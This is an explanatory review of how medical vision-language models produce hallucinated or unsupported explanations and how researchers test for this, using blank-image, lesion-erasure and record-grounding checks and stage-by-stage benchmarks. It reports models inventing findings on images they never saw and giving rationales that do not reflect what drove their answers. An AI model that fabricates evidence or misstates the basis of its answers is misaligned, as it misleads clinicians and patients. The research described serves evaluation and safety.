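# Hallucinated and Unsupported Reasoning in Machine-Generated Medical Explanations: How It Arises and How It Is Filtered

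## What a machine-generated medical explanation is and how it can go wrong

Medical question answering is the use of computer systems to answer questions about health, disease or a particular patient. Many questions consist only of text, such as a paragraph describing a patient's symptoms and test results, from which the system must pick the most likely diagnosis or the best next treatment. Others include a medical image, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of tissue under a microscope, and answering them is called medical visual question answering, or medical VQA. *SLAKE* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2021) describes hoped-for uses such as a second opinion for doctors, practice for students, and a way for patients to learn about their own condition.

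Early medical visual question answering (VQA) systems gave answers without reasons. Developers usually treated the task as classification, so the system chose from a fixed list of answers from its training data. Large language models, which write text one word (or piece of a word) at a time, removed that limit. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. If asked whether a lung has collapsed, it can answer "yes" and add that the lung's edge is visible some way in from the chest wall.

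A rationale, or explanation, is the text a model gives in support of an answer. A chain of thought is a rationale written as a series of steps before the final answer. Each new word depends on the words before it, so these steps can shape the answer. *MedCoT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a medical VQA system built from several models. One function produces the rationale from an image and a question (*R* = *f*(*I*, *Q*)), and another produces the answer from the rationale, image and question (*A* = *g*(*R*, *I*, *Q*)). Because the answer also depends directly on the image and question, it may depend little or not at all on the rationale. The objective compares *A* with a known correct answer, but there is no reference rationale to compare with *R*.

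### What the explanations are for

Clinicians read rationales to judge answers. A doctor given only a "yes" must trust the system or redo the work, whereas an explanation gives the doctor something to examine. Liu and colleagues argue in the MedCoT paper that a traceable path from input to conclusion is essential for validating results and for users' trust. But a bad explanation can also earn trust. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* that false medical output often uses the right technical terms and appears logically coherent, which makes it hard to recognise without expert scrutiny.

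Developers also train new models on rationales, because a model that learns from worked explanations as well as answers may reason better. Explanations by doctors are slow and expensive to obtain, so many developers have a large model write them. A rationale that one model writes to train another is called a synthetic rationale. For example, *S-Chain* (Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors' annotations with rationales from the commercial model GPT-4.1, which received the image, the question and the correct answer and had to supply the reasoning. A rationale produced this way justifies a conclusion the model was already given. A mistake in it can also spread further than a mistake shown to one doctor, because the new model may learn to repeat it.

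### The question sets

Four public collections of questions recur in research on these explanations.

- VQA-RAD holds 3,515 questions about 315 head, chest and abdominal images, each from a different patient. Lau, Gayen and colleagues (2018), in *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images*, had 15 clinical trainees write them as if asking a colleague. (The smaller figure of 2,248 that also circulates leaves out the questions built from templates.)
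- SLAKE holds 14,028 questions in English and Chinese about 642 X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, with physicians' outlines of organs and diseases and a small database of medical facts such as the function of the heart.
- PathVQA holds 32,799 questions about 4,998 pathology images, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *PathVQA*, took from two textbooks and an online library. Software turned the captions into questions, and the researchers then proofread them.
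- MedQA has no images. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, gathered multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams and mock exams: 12,723 from the United States, 34,251 from mainland China and 14,123 from Taiwan.

Their answer keys are not all equally reliable. Software made PathVQA's "no" questions by replacing a phrase in a caption with a random one from another caption, so they are unlike the questions a pathologist would ask. Two pathologists wrote the questions for *PathOPEN* (2026), a newer and much smaller set, which pathologists rated higher than a filtered PathVQA for answer quality and grounding in the image. VQA-RAD's weakness is that the same image can appear in both training and test data, because its creators chose test questions at random and each image had about ten questions. *Location-Aware Fine-Grained Representation Learning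 for Medical Vision Foundation Models* (2026) splits the data differently to avoid this leakage.

The larger gap for studying explanations is that all four sets provide a correct answer to each question but no correct explanation. A score on them measures how often a model answers correctly, so judging its reasons requires other criteria.

### Four ways to judge an explanation

An explanation can stand in a good or bad relation to four things: the evidence, the truth, the question, and the model's own decision.

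A statement is *grounded* if a reader can trace it to a region of the image, an entry in the patient record or a cited source. The region of interest is the part of an image that bears on the question, and annotators usually mark it with a rectangle called a bounding box. A statement is *factual* if it is true of the patient and agrees with current medical knowledge. It is *relevant* if it helps answer the question. A rationale is *faithful* if it reflects what determined the model's answer.

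One of these relations can fail while the others hold, and this happens more easily than everyday talk of a "good explanation" suggests. Each case below is a hypothetical example in which only one relation fails.

| Relation | What it connects | A case where it alone fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Statement and evidence | Given only a chest X-ray and asked about cancer risk, a model writes that the patient smokes, and rests its answer on that. The patient does smoke, but nothing in the image shows it. |
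| Factual | Statement and truth | A model advises against penicillin because the record lists an allergy. The entry is there, but it is a clerical error. |
| Relevant | Statement and question | Asked whether a rib is broken, a model notes correctly that the heart is of normal size, and bases its answer on that. |
| Faithful | Rationale and decision | A model correctly describes the visible edge of a collapsed lung, but its "yes" came from the wording of the question, which in training usually went with "yes". |

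The last case is plausible. Earlier research had found that VQA models can learn statistical patterns in the answers in their training data, so the SLAKE team balanced its answers. For example, it asked "Is this a study of the abdomen?" as often about abdominal images as about other images.

Each relation also calls for a different kind of check. A reviewer can check grounding using only the materials the model had. Checking factual accuracy requires outside knowledge, either from a second look at the patient or from up-to-date medicine. Checking relevance takes clinical judgement about what would settle the question. Checking faithfulness requires experiments on the model, such as altering the rationale or the input and seeing whether the answer changes, because reading the explanation cannot establish it.

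Recorded errors often break more than one relation at once. Kim and colleagues give the example of software that transcribed a speaker recalling a viral illness and added that the speaker took "Hyperactivated Antibiotics". Those words are not in the reference transcript, and no such medicine exists. In another of their examples, a model recommended tetracycline for suspected Lyme disease in a pregnant woman. The recommendation answers the question but is medically wrong; amoxicillin is the safe and effective choice.

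Such errors are usually called *hallucinations*, meaning fluent model output that is false or that the available evidence does not support. Kim and colleagues use the term more broadly, counting any misleading medical content as a medical hallucination. The word "expert" can also mislead. It ought to mean a person with medical training, but the "specialists" that write and review rationales in MedCoT are both the language model Gemini Pro 1.5. These labels have already caused confusion, as a comparison table by Le-Duc and colleagues lists MedCoT's rationales as "human-verified".

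### One sentence, four checks

In an example from the MedCoT paper, a model was asked whether a chest X-ray showed a localized mass. It wrote that the image showed "bilateral interstitial infiltrates, which could indicate the presence of a localized mass". The rationale is easy to read, and Liu and colleagues call it "highly interpretable", but they also use it to show the kind of flaw that a later step in their system should correct.

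Healthy lungs are full of air and look dark on an X-ray. An infiltrate is an area that looks whiter than it should because fluid, cells or other material has collected there. "Interstitial" means the material is in the thin supporting tissue around the air sacs, and "bilateral" means both lungs are affected. A teaching case from the Southwest Journal of Pulmonary and Critical Care (SWJPCC) describes fine lines and net-like shadows spread through both lungs on such an X-ray. A localized mass, by contrast, is a lump in one place.

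Doctors associate the two patterns with different conditions. *Multifocal Pneumonia*, a teaching case from the American Academy of Family Physicians, links interstitial infiltrates to viral pneumonia and reports that bacterial pneumonia typically whitens one confined area. According to I.M. Matters' *MKSAP quiz inpatient with fever dry cough shortness of breath* (2023), fluid on the lungs typically produces symmetrical infiltrates in both lungs. Viral pneumonia and fluid both affect the lungs widely, so netting across both lungs gives no reason to expect a single lump, though a patient can have both.

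The model's sentence makes two claims, one about infiltrates and one about a mass, and they fare differently.

It is unclear whether the infiltrate claim is *grounded*. An infiltrate would be visible if present, and a radiologist with the film could check for it, but the sentence doesn't mark a region. The mass claim is not grounded, because it gives no position, size or outline and cites no source for the supposed link between infiltrates and masses.

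Whether the explanation is factual depends partly on whether this patient has infiltrates, which again can't be determined without a reading of the film. The inference from infiltrates to a mass is medically unsound, even when hedged with "could". A copy of the VQA-RAD test questions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, includes "Is there a localized mass?" with the reference answer "no", which hints that this patient has no mass. However, only the wording is known to match, and the question may refer to a different image.

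The mass claim is relevant because the question is about a mass. The infiltrate claim is irrelevant, since diffuse shadowing does little to settle whether there is a localized lump. It seems relevant only because the sentence falsely connects it to the mass. A reader who does not know what an interstitial infiltrate is has no way to notice the error.

Even a careful reading of the sentence can't show whether it is *faithful*. In MedCoT, a separate, smaller model gives the final answer, and the rationale is only one of its inputs, so the sentence may or may not affect that answer.

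So the sentence clearly passes only one test, which is staying on the subject. Its most serious fault is the inference connecting its two claims. Checking only the visible finding would miss this fault, because a radiologist could confirm the infiltrates and the reasoning would still be wrong.

### The complaint against automatic rationales

In October 2025, Le-Duc and colleagues introduced S-Chain, a collection of brain scans with explanations by doctors. They argued that automatically generated chains of thought often lack structure, giving free-text explanations with no explicit link to particular image regions. They added that these chains are prone to factual mistakes and hallucinations, and frequently include "redundant or clinically irrelevant content that is difficult to filter out".

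In effect, this criticism is that synthetic rationales fail on grounding, fact and relevance together. In one of their own examples, doctors recorded no brain shrinkage on a scan and only the widening of one narrow cleft, but GPT-4.1's rationale described a lesion in the left frontal region pressing on the tissue beside it.

Some parts of the complaint are better supported than others. Anyone can confirm the missing link to image regions by opening a text-only dataset, because it is a matter of format. For the errors and irrelevant material, the paper cites two benchmark papers, one on hallucination in medical vision-language models and one on reasoning with images in general. Such benchmarks can show that models produce this content. The difficulty of filtering it out is a separate claim and depends on the filter used.

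The complaint also leaves out faithfulness in the sense defined above. Le-Duc and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful when it matches the visual evidence it describes, which is grounding. A rationale could meet that standard by tying every statement to the correct box on the scan and still have played no part in the model's answer.

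## Explanations not tied to the image or the patient record

Free text has no built-in way to link a statement to its source. A sentence such as "there is fluid at the base of the right lung" leaves the reader to find the fluid. An arrow drawn by a radiologist or a bounding box would show where it is on the image.

Suppose a model receives one chest X-ray and nothing else, and writes three sentences about it.

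- "There is fluid at the base of the right lung." The film shows the fluid, so the statement is true and traceable, although the reader has to know where to look.
- "The patient takes a diuretic." The patient does, but no X-ray can show it. The statement is true and untraceable.
- "The fluid has increased since the last film." The patient has never had another film. The model invented the comparison.

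All three kinds of statement are equally fluent, and a reader who has only the film can't tell the second from the third. A true but untraceable statement is therefore a warning sign even when it is harmless, because a model that guesses one patient's medicines correctly may guess the next's wrongly.

### The image-replacement test

Checking every statement against a film takes a radiologist's time. A cheaper test keeps the question the same and changes the image. Researchers first ask a set of questions with the real images and record the accuracy. They then ask the same questions with each image replaced in one or more of these ways:

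- a blank image, usually plain grey;
- a scrambled image, cut into small squares and shuffled, so that the colours and textures remain but the anatomy does not;
- no image at all;
- a similar image for which the correct answer is different.

Finally, researchers compare the accuracies. A common measure is the blank drop, the accuracy with real images minus the accuracy with blank ones. If a model scores 80% with real images and 75% with blank ones, the images added only five points. The other 75 points came from the wording, such as symptoms described in the question, or from luck, since random guessing gets about half of yes/no questions right. When the real image is replaced with a similar one that has a different correct answer, a model that uses the image should change its answer, so its score on the original answer key should fall sharply.

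A blank image also makes the explanation easy to judge. Any finding that the model describes in a grey square is invented.

### The Italian exam questions

*Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues, November 2025) ran the blank version of the test on four commercial models. The researchers picked 60 multiple-choice questions from an Italian state exam for doctors that seemed to require the image. Each question had a short case description in Italian and five possible answers, and each model answered the full set ten times.

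| Model | Real images | Blank images | Drop in points | Drop in questions (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 55.3% | 27.9 | about 17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.0% | 79.5% | 8.5 | about 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8% | 77.2% | 5.6 | about 3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.7% | 81.3% | 2.4 | about 1 |

Without the images, three of the four models scored above human candidates' 2024 average of 74.8%, although that average covers the whole exam rather than these 60 questions. Those three models' scores differ by only a few questions, too few to rank them.

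Felizzi and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's large drop in accuracy as the best evidence of dependence on images. They also report that the drop occurred largely because GPT-4o refused to answer, which is the right response to a blank image but is scored as wrong. The drop therefore shows mostly that GPT-4o detected the missing image, and much less about how well it reads a real one.

The explanations were worse than the scores. The correct answer to a question about a heart attack described a particular change on an electrocardiogram (ECG), the tracing of the heart's electrical activity. Several models, given a blank placeholder instead of the image, confidently described ECG findings that matched whichever answer they had chosen. On another question, GPT-5-mini correctly diagnosed complete heart block, in which signals from the heart's upper chambers fail to reach the lower ones. It cited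 a slow pulse, with the upper chambers beating faster than the lower, on a tracing it had never received. Felizzi and colleagues suspect that the models chose an answer first and made up the visual reasons afterwards.

Even GPT-4o, the most cautious of the four, seems to have given an unsupported explanation once. It identified a harmless skin growth without the photographs and cited "comedo-like openings" and "pseudo-horn cysts", which doctors look for with a magnifying instrument. Felizzi and colleagues present this as sound reasoning from the text, but their summary of the case description mentions neither feature.

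In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from questions in 20 medical and general categories. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, still described the absent images in over 60% of cases on average. The invented findings were biased towards disease. When the team asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to interpret each of several kinds of missing image, heart attacks and skin cancers were among the common diagnoses, so a failed upload could lead to an urgent referral. A model's confidence also gives little warning that an image is missing or unrelated. *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the probability models assigned to their chosen answer, yes or no, averaged about 0.79 with a black image or none, and 0.90 with a random medical image.

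High accuracy without images can also result from flaws in the questions. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on a large set of chest X-ray questions, without the images, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average on the held-out test. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), having the image raised models' accuracy by 1 to 77 points across ten subject areas. A small drop in accuracy when images are removed from one question set therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores images everywhere.

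### The five-condition study

In July 2026, Zafar, Murali and colleagues published a fuller version of the test in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, using the real image and all four replacements. They took 100 questions each from PathVQA, SLAKE, VQA-RAD and a fourth set, PMC-VQA. They compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, with three versions of it that had been trained further. Two had been rewarded for correct answers, one on text-only medical questions and the other on questions with images. The third, the team's own model CORAL, received an additional reward if its answer changed when a similar image replaced the real one.

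| Model | Real | Blank | Scrambled | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.5% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 34.5% |
| Rewarded on text questions | 56.3% | 44.8% | 45.8% | 47.0% |
| Rewarded on image questions | 58.8% | 46.3% | 48.8% | 54.8% |
| CORAL | 63.3% | 51.0% | 46.8% | 50.8% |

The model in the third row was trained on questions with images, yet it lost only 4 points when the image was removed, whereas the original model lost 22. Rewarding correct answers can evidently make a model better at guessing from the wording. The choice of replacement also matters, since a grey square lowered this model's accuracy three times as much as no image did.

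CORAL had the highest accuracy with real images, but its reward did not make it use them reliably. It gave the same answer with the real and the scrambled image 70% of the time, compared with 52% for the original model.

For the similar-image condition, Zafar and colleagues used larger samples and added general-purpose question sets. Swapping the image lowered scores by at most 6.5 points on medical questions and by 48 to 61 points on general ones. Part of this large gap may come from how they chose the swaps. To train CORAL, they took the most similar image whose recorded answer was different, but their description does not require both answers to be for the same question. Medical datasets often have several questions per image, and some training pairs had a similarity score of 1.00, the score for identical images. If the test swaps followed the same rule, the original answer would sometimes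 still have been correct, and a model that used the image properly would have kept it.

The study's "visual hallucination rate" counts questions that a model gets wrong with the real image and right with the scrambled one, so despite its name, it doesn't examine any explanation. The "visual reliance score" is the accuracy with real images minus the accuracy with scrambled ones, which the study calls "shuffled". In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, "shuffled" meant a different image picked at random, so the two papers' scores are not comparable.

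### Erasing only the finding

Replacing a whole image is a limited test, because a model may notice that an image is blank and still ignore the detail that matters in a real one. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) removed only the abnormality. They used software to paint over a polyp or tumour with plausible healthy tissue, then asked the model whether the finding was present. As a control, they used the same software to paint over an equal area elsewhere, leaving the abnormality intact.

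The score is the share of erased images on which the model answers "absent" or refers the case to someone else, minus the same share for the control images. A perfect model scores 1. A model that always answers "absent" scores 0, as does one that only detects editing, because it treats both kinds of image alike.

Nine commercial models scored between 0.27 and 0.47. They reported the finding on 41% to 62% of the images from which it had been erased but on none of the blank grey images, so a test using only blank images would have missed these errors in all nine models.

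Some erasures may have left traces of the abnormality, but the models still reported the finding 43% of the time on 20 erasures that specialists accepted. The team also trained a small model on edited images, and it then reported only about 10% of erased lesions. It did no better than before the training on unedited pairs of colonoscopy frames from the same patient, one with a polyp and one without, so much of what it had learned seems specific to edited images.

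### Claims missing from the patient record

A patient record is in one way easier to check than an image, because a claim can be linked to a dated entry. But records are incomplete, so a treatment missing from the record may still have taken place. A claim that an image shows a polyp, by contrast, is wrong if no polyp is in the frame.

Ye, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *CuraView*, had to decide how to treat such gaps. Their system, published in May 2026, checks hospital discharge summaries one sentence at a time. It arranges a patient's diagnoses, drugs and test results into a network, retrieves the entries closest to the sentence, and has a language model grade the support:

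- E1, strong support: the record states the claim.
- E2, weak support: the record implies it, as long-term use of the drug metformin implies diabetes.
- E3, no support: the record contains nothing for or against it.
- E4, contradiction: the record states otherwise, for example pneumonia where the summary has tuberculosis.

An "invented fact" is a clinically relevant claim for which the search finds no supporting evidence and no conflicting evidence, such as an appendix operation that appears nowhere in the record. (Ye and colleagues call all such errors "faithfulness hallucinations", but the relation they check is grounding.)

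To test the system, the researchers had a model insert errors into real summaries and ran the checker on 1,103 sentences from 50 patients. It caught 91% of the contradictions, and 77% of its contradiction alarms were correct. Together, these rates give an F1 score of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. The F1 score for labelling invented facts was only 0.11, the lowest of seven error types, although the checker may have flagged some of them as other types of error.

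That weakness matters because invention seems to be the most common error in practice. When Ye and colleagues ran the checker on 25 summaries written by Meditron-7B, an open medical model, it flagged 45 of 154 sentences, 38 of them as inventions. No doctor reviewed those flags, and some may be false alarms. In the main test, the checker flagged a correct statement that a dehydrated patient received fluids through a drip. The discharge instructions implied the treatment, but the procedure records had no separate entry for it. The definition of invention depends on what the search retrieves, so a poor search or a badly kept record can make a true statement look invented.

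### What happens to an unsupported claim later

An invented detail can do more damage if the model goes on to reason from it. Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MedBench v5*, followed such claims through conversations in which the facts of a case arrive over several turns. At each turn a model judge lists the factual claims in the answer. It marks a claim as unsupported if the information released so far does not back it, or if it conflicts with the case or the reference answers. The main measure is the persistence ratio:

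persistence = unsupported claims that reappear in later turns ÷ unsupported claims first made

The researchers ran 90 cases in eight versions each. In some versions they withheld key evidence, delivered it late or added a contradiction, and in others they combined these changes. Combining missing and late evidence did the most harm. On cases with images, the persistence ratio rose from 0.05 to 0.33 for GPT-5.5, from 0.11 to 0.35 for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 0.11 to 0.39 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The ratio also rose for every model tested on the text and agent cases.

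Other measures changed much less. The share of GPT-5.5's factual claims that were unsupported rose from 5% to 12%, and the share of evidence items for its final conclusion that were unsupported rose from 3% to 7%. Someone who read only the conclusion would therefore miss most of the change.

The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 15 image cases and a model did the judging. Ding and colleagues compared automatic scores with human ratings for a different part of the benchmark and found only fair agreement. They report no such comparison for the claim-by-claim labels.

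### Is every unstated claim a hallucination?

Under the definition in MedBench v5, if a model suspects an ulcer and states it as fact before the test results arrive, the claim is unsupported at that turn even if the results later confirm it, which doctors may find odd.

A strict rule that counts everything unstated in the conversation as a hallucination protects doctors who read the note later. They were not in the room, so they rely on the note as evidence of what happened. If a claim has no source in the conversation, they can't check it or tell a good inference from a fabrication. Reviewers can also apply the rule without deciding which inferences are medically sound.

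*Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) objects that the rule is based on a misunderstanding of what a clinical note is for. The researchers work for Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software, and they studied SOAP notes, which record what the patient reports (subjective), what the doctor finds (objective), the assessment and the plan. Clinicians writing these notes translate everyday words into medical terms and infer likely diagnoses. A system penalised for doing the same might produce notes that match the conversation but leave out the medical reasoning.

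In one study, a model judged machine-written notes from 100 consultations in two ways. Under a literal rule, it marked 35.2% of claims as hallucinated. When it accepted paraphrase and reasonable inference and could consult medical reference data, it marked 9.1%. Human annotators marked 10.4%. The similar averages are encouraging, but the model and the humans may have marked different claims.

One of their consultations tests both rules. A man has had burning pain in his upper stomach for three weeks, mostly after meals and at night. He takes ibuprofen daily, often without food, and Zestril for blood pressure. The doctor stops the ibuprofen, prescribes a drug to protect the stomach and orders tests, including one for a bacterium that causes ulcers.

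| Claim in the note | What the conversation contains | Literal rule | Inference rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nausea "without emesis" | Nausea, no vomiting | Hallucinated | Supported |
| Takes lisinopril | Takes Zestril, a brand of lisinopril | Hallucinated | Supported |
| Peptic ulcer disease | Symptoms, ibuprofen use and a test for a cause of ulcers, but no stated diagnosis | Hallucinated | Supported |
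| "Alert, in no acute distress" | No remark on his general state | Hallucinated | Supported |
| Consider referral to a stomach specialist | No mention of a referral | Hallucinated | Supported |

The literal rule is wrong about the first two claims, which only translate the patient's words. The ulcer claim is harder to judge. An ulcer is a reasonable suspicion, but the note lists "Peptic ulcer disease" before any test result and without "suspected" or "likely", so a later reader could take it for an established diagnosis.

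The inference rule is too generous on the last two claims. "In no acute distress" is an observation that nobody in the conversation made. Vachhani and colleagues accept it as a standard phrase for a patient with normal vital signs, but the transcript contains no vital signs. The doctor also did not mention the referral, and a plan records what the doctor decided, even if the referral may well be good practice. The same sentence of the note proposes an endoscopy, although under Vachhani and colleagues' own rules any procedure not mentioned in the conversation is a hallucination.

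Two other details are missing from their list of judged claims. The note gives the man's age as 54, which may be correct and come from his chart but can't be traced to the conversation. It also lists "a 15 pack-year history" of smoking. A pack-year, which doctors use to judge the risk of lung cancer, is a pack a day for a year. The man said only that he had smoked for about fifteen years, so the figure assumes a daily amount he never gave, even though it looks like a restatement of his words.

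The support a claim needs depends on what kind of claim it is, so whether the source states it word for word and whether it is medically plausible are both poor tests. A translation needs only a source with the same meaning. Someone must have actually made an observation or decision for the note to report it. An inference is legitimate if the note presents it as one and names its grounds. For example, "suspected ulcer, given daily ibuprofen and pain after meals" goes beyond what the doctor said, but a reader can trace every part of it.

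## False statements: errors of seeing, recalling and inferring

A model can make a false statement about a patient because it misreads the image, recalls medical facts incorrectly, or draws a conclusion that doesn't follow from a correct reading and correct facts. The final answer doesn't show which error occurred. *ClinHallu* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question whose correct answer is "fat", where any of the three errors can lead a model to answer "abscess" (a pocket of pus).

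Suppose, for illustration, that the image is a CT scan, on which fat looks darker than fluid.

| Where the error enters | What the model sees | What the model recalls | Does "abscess" follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | A patch as grey as fluid (false) | Fat looks darker than fluid | Yes |
| Recalling | A patch darker than fluid | Pus looks darker than other fluids (false) | Yes |
| Inferring | A patch darker than fluid | Fat looks darker than fluid | No |

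A reviewer who checks only the logic would pass the explanations in the top two rows.

Errors of seeing can be serious. Mercor, which supplies AI training data, gave several leading models a normal ECG from a patient who needed only treatment for acid reflux (Mercor, 2026). Every model reported heart disease. Claude Opus 4.7 described signs of a heart attack on every run and recommended aspirin, blood thinners and an emergency transfer. Those recommendations would have been sensible if the ECG had looked as the model described. This was a single case in the company's own test.

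HLTH (2026), a health-industry network, describes an error of inference about a patient whose dry cough began before the first dose of enalapril, a blood pressure drug. Enalapril is an ACE inhibitor, a class of drugs known for causing dry coughs. Some models blamed the drug anyway, and some recommended stopping it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so after noting that the cough came first, so its conclusion contradicted the dates and pharmacology it had right. *Clinical AI cough test exposes timeline reasoning failures* attributes such answers to a familiar pattern outweighing the order of events, though one vignette can't establish the cause.

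Some errors don't fit well into the categories of seeing, recalling and inferring. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MHB*, planted traps in clinical tasks, such as fabricated data and guidelines that don't exist. Even the best model they tested, Claude 4 Sonnet, had a hallucination rate of 29.1%. A model that accepts an invented guideline has read its input correctly, and the falsehood came from the person asking. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* uses seven categories instead, including separate ones for false medical facts, faulty chains of reasoning, fabricated citations and distortion of the material supplied.

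### How ClinHallu separates the stages

Yang and colleagues published ClinHallu in June 2026. It contains 7,031 questions from VQA-RAD, PathVQA and two harder sets, MedFrameQA, whose questions involve several images, and MedXpertQA, which aims at expert-level reasoning. A model must write its explanation in three labelled parts before it answers:

- visual recognition, which describes the image without a diagnosis;
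- knowledge recall, which states relevant medicine without mentioning the image;
- reasoning integration, which combines the two.

In one example, the question is what kind of MRI scan an image is. The visual part is the observation that fluid in the brain is bright. The knowledge part is the fact that fluid is bright on a T2-weighted scan and dark on a T1-weighted one. The reasoning part combines these to reach the answer, "T2-weighted MRI".

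Each question comes with a reference explanation in the same three parts. Qwen3.5-Plus wrote these references from the image and question, without seeing the answer. A second model, Qwen3.5-27B, discarded any that lacked a part or didn't support the correct answer. It also served as the model judge, scoring the answers and explanations of the 11 models under test.

To find out which stage causes wrong answers, the researchers replace part of a model's explanation with the reference and have the model continue from there.

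| Replacement | What the model receives | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | Reference image description | Knowledge, reasoning and answer |
| Knowledge | Its own image description and the reference knowledge | Reasoning and answer |
| Both | Reference description and knowledge | Reasoning and answer |

The hallucination rate for a stage is the share of questions on which the judge finds false or unsupported content in that stage:

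hallucination rate = questions with a flagged stage ÷ all questions

The judge scores the visual stage as the model wrote it, the knowledge stage only after the vision replacement, and the reasoning stage after both replacements. This prevents a misread image from lowering the scores of the later stages. But it also means only the visual rate describes an unaided explanation, and the reasoning rate omits any bad inference a model makes after misreading an image.

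In one case from the paper, an adolescent has hurt his hip in a track competition, and the question asks which muscle was responsible. The X-ray shows a small piece of bone pulled off just below the anterior inferior iliac spine, a bump on the front of the pelvis. The rectus femoris, a thigh muscle, attaches there, so it is the correct answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B instead reported a break in the neck of the thigh bone and answered that the gluteus medius, a buttock muscle, was responsible.

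The researchers then supplied the reference knowledge, a list of muscles and where they attach. The model still answered "gluteus medius" because it placed the attachment of the rectus femoris too far down, although the list gave the right location. This is a failure to use correct knowledge, but it doesn't count towards the reasoning rate because the model was still relying on its own image description. When the researchers supplied a reference image description as well, the model answered correctly.

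### What the models got wrong

Across the four question sets, all 11 models had their highest average hallucination rate in vision and their lowest in reasoning.

| Model | Correct answers | Visual | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 80.1% | 25.8% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.1% | 41.9% | 18.7% | 4.8% |
| MedGemma-4B (medical) | 53.2% | 51.1% | 33.4% | 30.5% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 52.7% | 52.2% | 27.3% | 13.6% |
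| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.7% | 65.9% | 45.5% | 18.1% |

MedGemma-4B's rate of reasoning hallucinations is inflated. Yang and colleagues explain that the model often failed to finish its explanation after a replacement, and the judge scored many of these unfinished explanations as hallucinations.

Models often answered correctly despite a flagged error in their image description. Qwen3.5-9B's share of correct answers and its visual hallucination rate add up to 111%, so it answered at least 11% of questions correctly after misdescribing something. A high visual hallucination rate therefore doesn't prove that visual errors cause most of the wrong answers. The replacements test this more directly, and the next table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the 11 models.

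| Part replaced | VQA-RAD | PathVQA | MedFrameQA | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | +15.5 | +12.7 | +13.2 | +13.8 |
| Knowledge | +4.6 | +12.3 | +15.7 | +33.4 |
| Both | +20.0 | +22.1 | +24.7 | +43.4 |

A correct image description helped most on VQA-RAD, where many questions are only about what an image shows, but on MedXpertQA correct knowledge helped more than twice as much as a correct description. Yang and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck depends on the questions and is not reasoning. Yet even on MedXpertQA, visual errors were more common than knowledge errors, with average rates of about 61% and 43%.

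An average gain can hide answers that got worse, so the researchers also report two other rates:

fix rate = wrong answers that become right ÷ all originally wrong answers

break rate = right answers that become wrong ÷ all originally right answers

The gain follows from these and the original accuracy:

gain = fix rate × (1 − accuracy) − break rate × accuracy

On MedXpertQA, the models originally answered about 43% of questions correctly. Reference knowledge corrected 64% of the wrong answers, adding about 37 points, but made 10% of the right answers wrong, subtracting about 4. This gives the 33-point gain in the table. The reference image description corrected 42% of the wrong answers and made 22% of the right ones wrong. On VQA-RAD, the description corrected 73% of the wrong answers, while the knowledge corrected only 29%.

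Surprisingly, more than a fifth of right answers became wrong after the models received a correct description. Chance probably explains some of this. The models' settings made their output vary from run to run, so asking the same question again would correct some answers and spoil others, especially lucky guesses. Yang and colleagues don't report such a rerun. Random variation should affect the average gains less, since corrections and new errors partly cancel out.

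### Whether the references give the answer away

A replacement is a fair test only if it corrects one stage and does nothing else, and the reference knowledge may do more. Qwen3.5-Plus had the image and the question when it wrote all three parts. It was instructed to keep the image out of the knowledge part, but the filter checked only format and agreement with the correct answer, so the model could have selected facts because they fit the image.

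On MedXpertQA, the judge flagged Qwen2.5-VL-7B's image descriptions as flawed on 78% of the questions. Adding reference knowledge while keeping those descriptions raised the model's accuracy from 25% to 63%, so it must have answered at least 41% of the questions correctly despite a flawed description. Either the flaws rarely mattered, or the question and the supplied knowledge were enough to pick the right option without the image.

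Supplying both the reference description and the reference knowledge leaves the model even less to work out. In the hip case, the description names the damaged spot and the knowledge names the muscle attached to it, so the model only has to match one name to another. With both references, the MedXpertQA accuracy of InternVL3.5-8B, a small general model, rose from 26.5%, little better than a random pick from five options, to 89.4%. If the remaining step is usually this easy, a low rate of reasoning errors is weak evidence of how the model would handle a hard inference. A useful control would supply the reference knowledge without any image or description. If accuracy stayed high, the knowledge text would be giving away the answer.

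The filter also removes questions for which Qwen3.5-Plus couldn't produce an explanation supporting the correct answer, so the benchmark underrepresents questions that are hard for that model. It also lets through explanations that reach the right answer from a false observation. The judge's instructions to trust the image over the reference reduce this danger, but they make the result depend on how well Qwen3.5-27B reads medical images. The models that write, filter and judge all come from one family, so they may share blind spots.

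The researchers checked the judge against two annotators with medical backgrounds, both from their own group, who labelled a 10% sample of the benchmark. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Label | Between the two annotators | Between annotators and judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answer correct | 0.919 | 0.872 |
| Visual hallucination | 0.861 | 0.831 |
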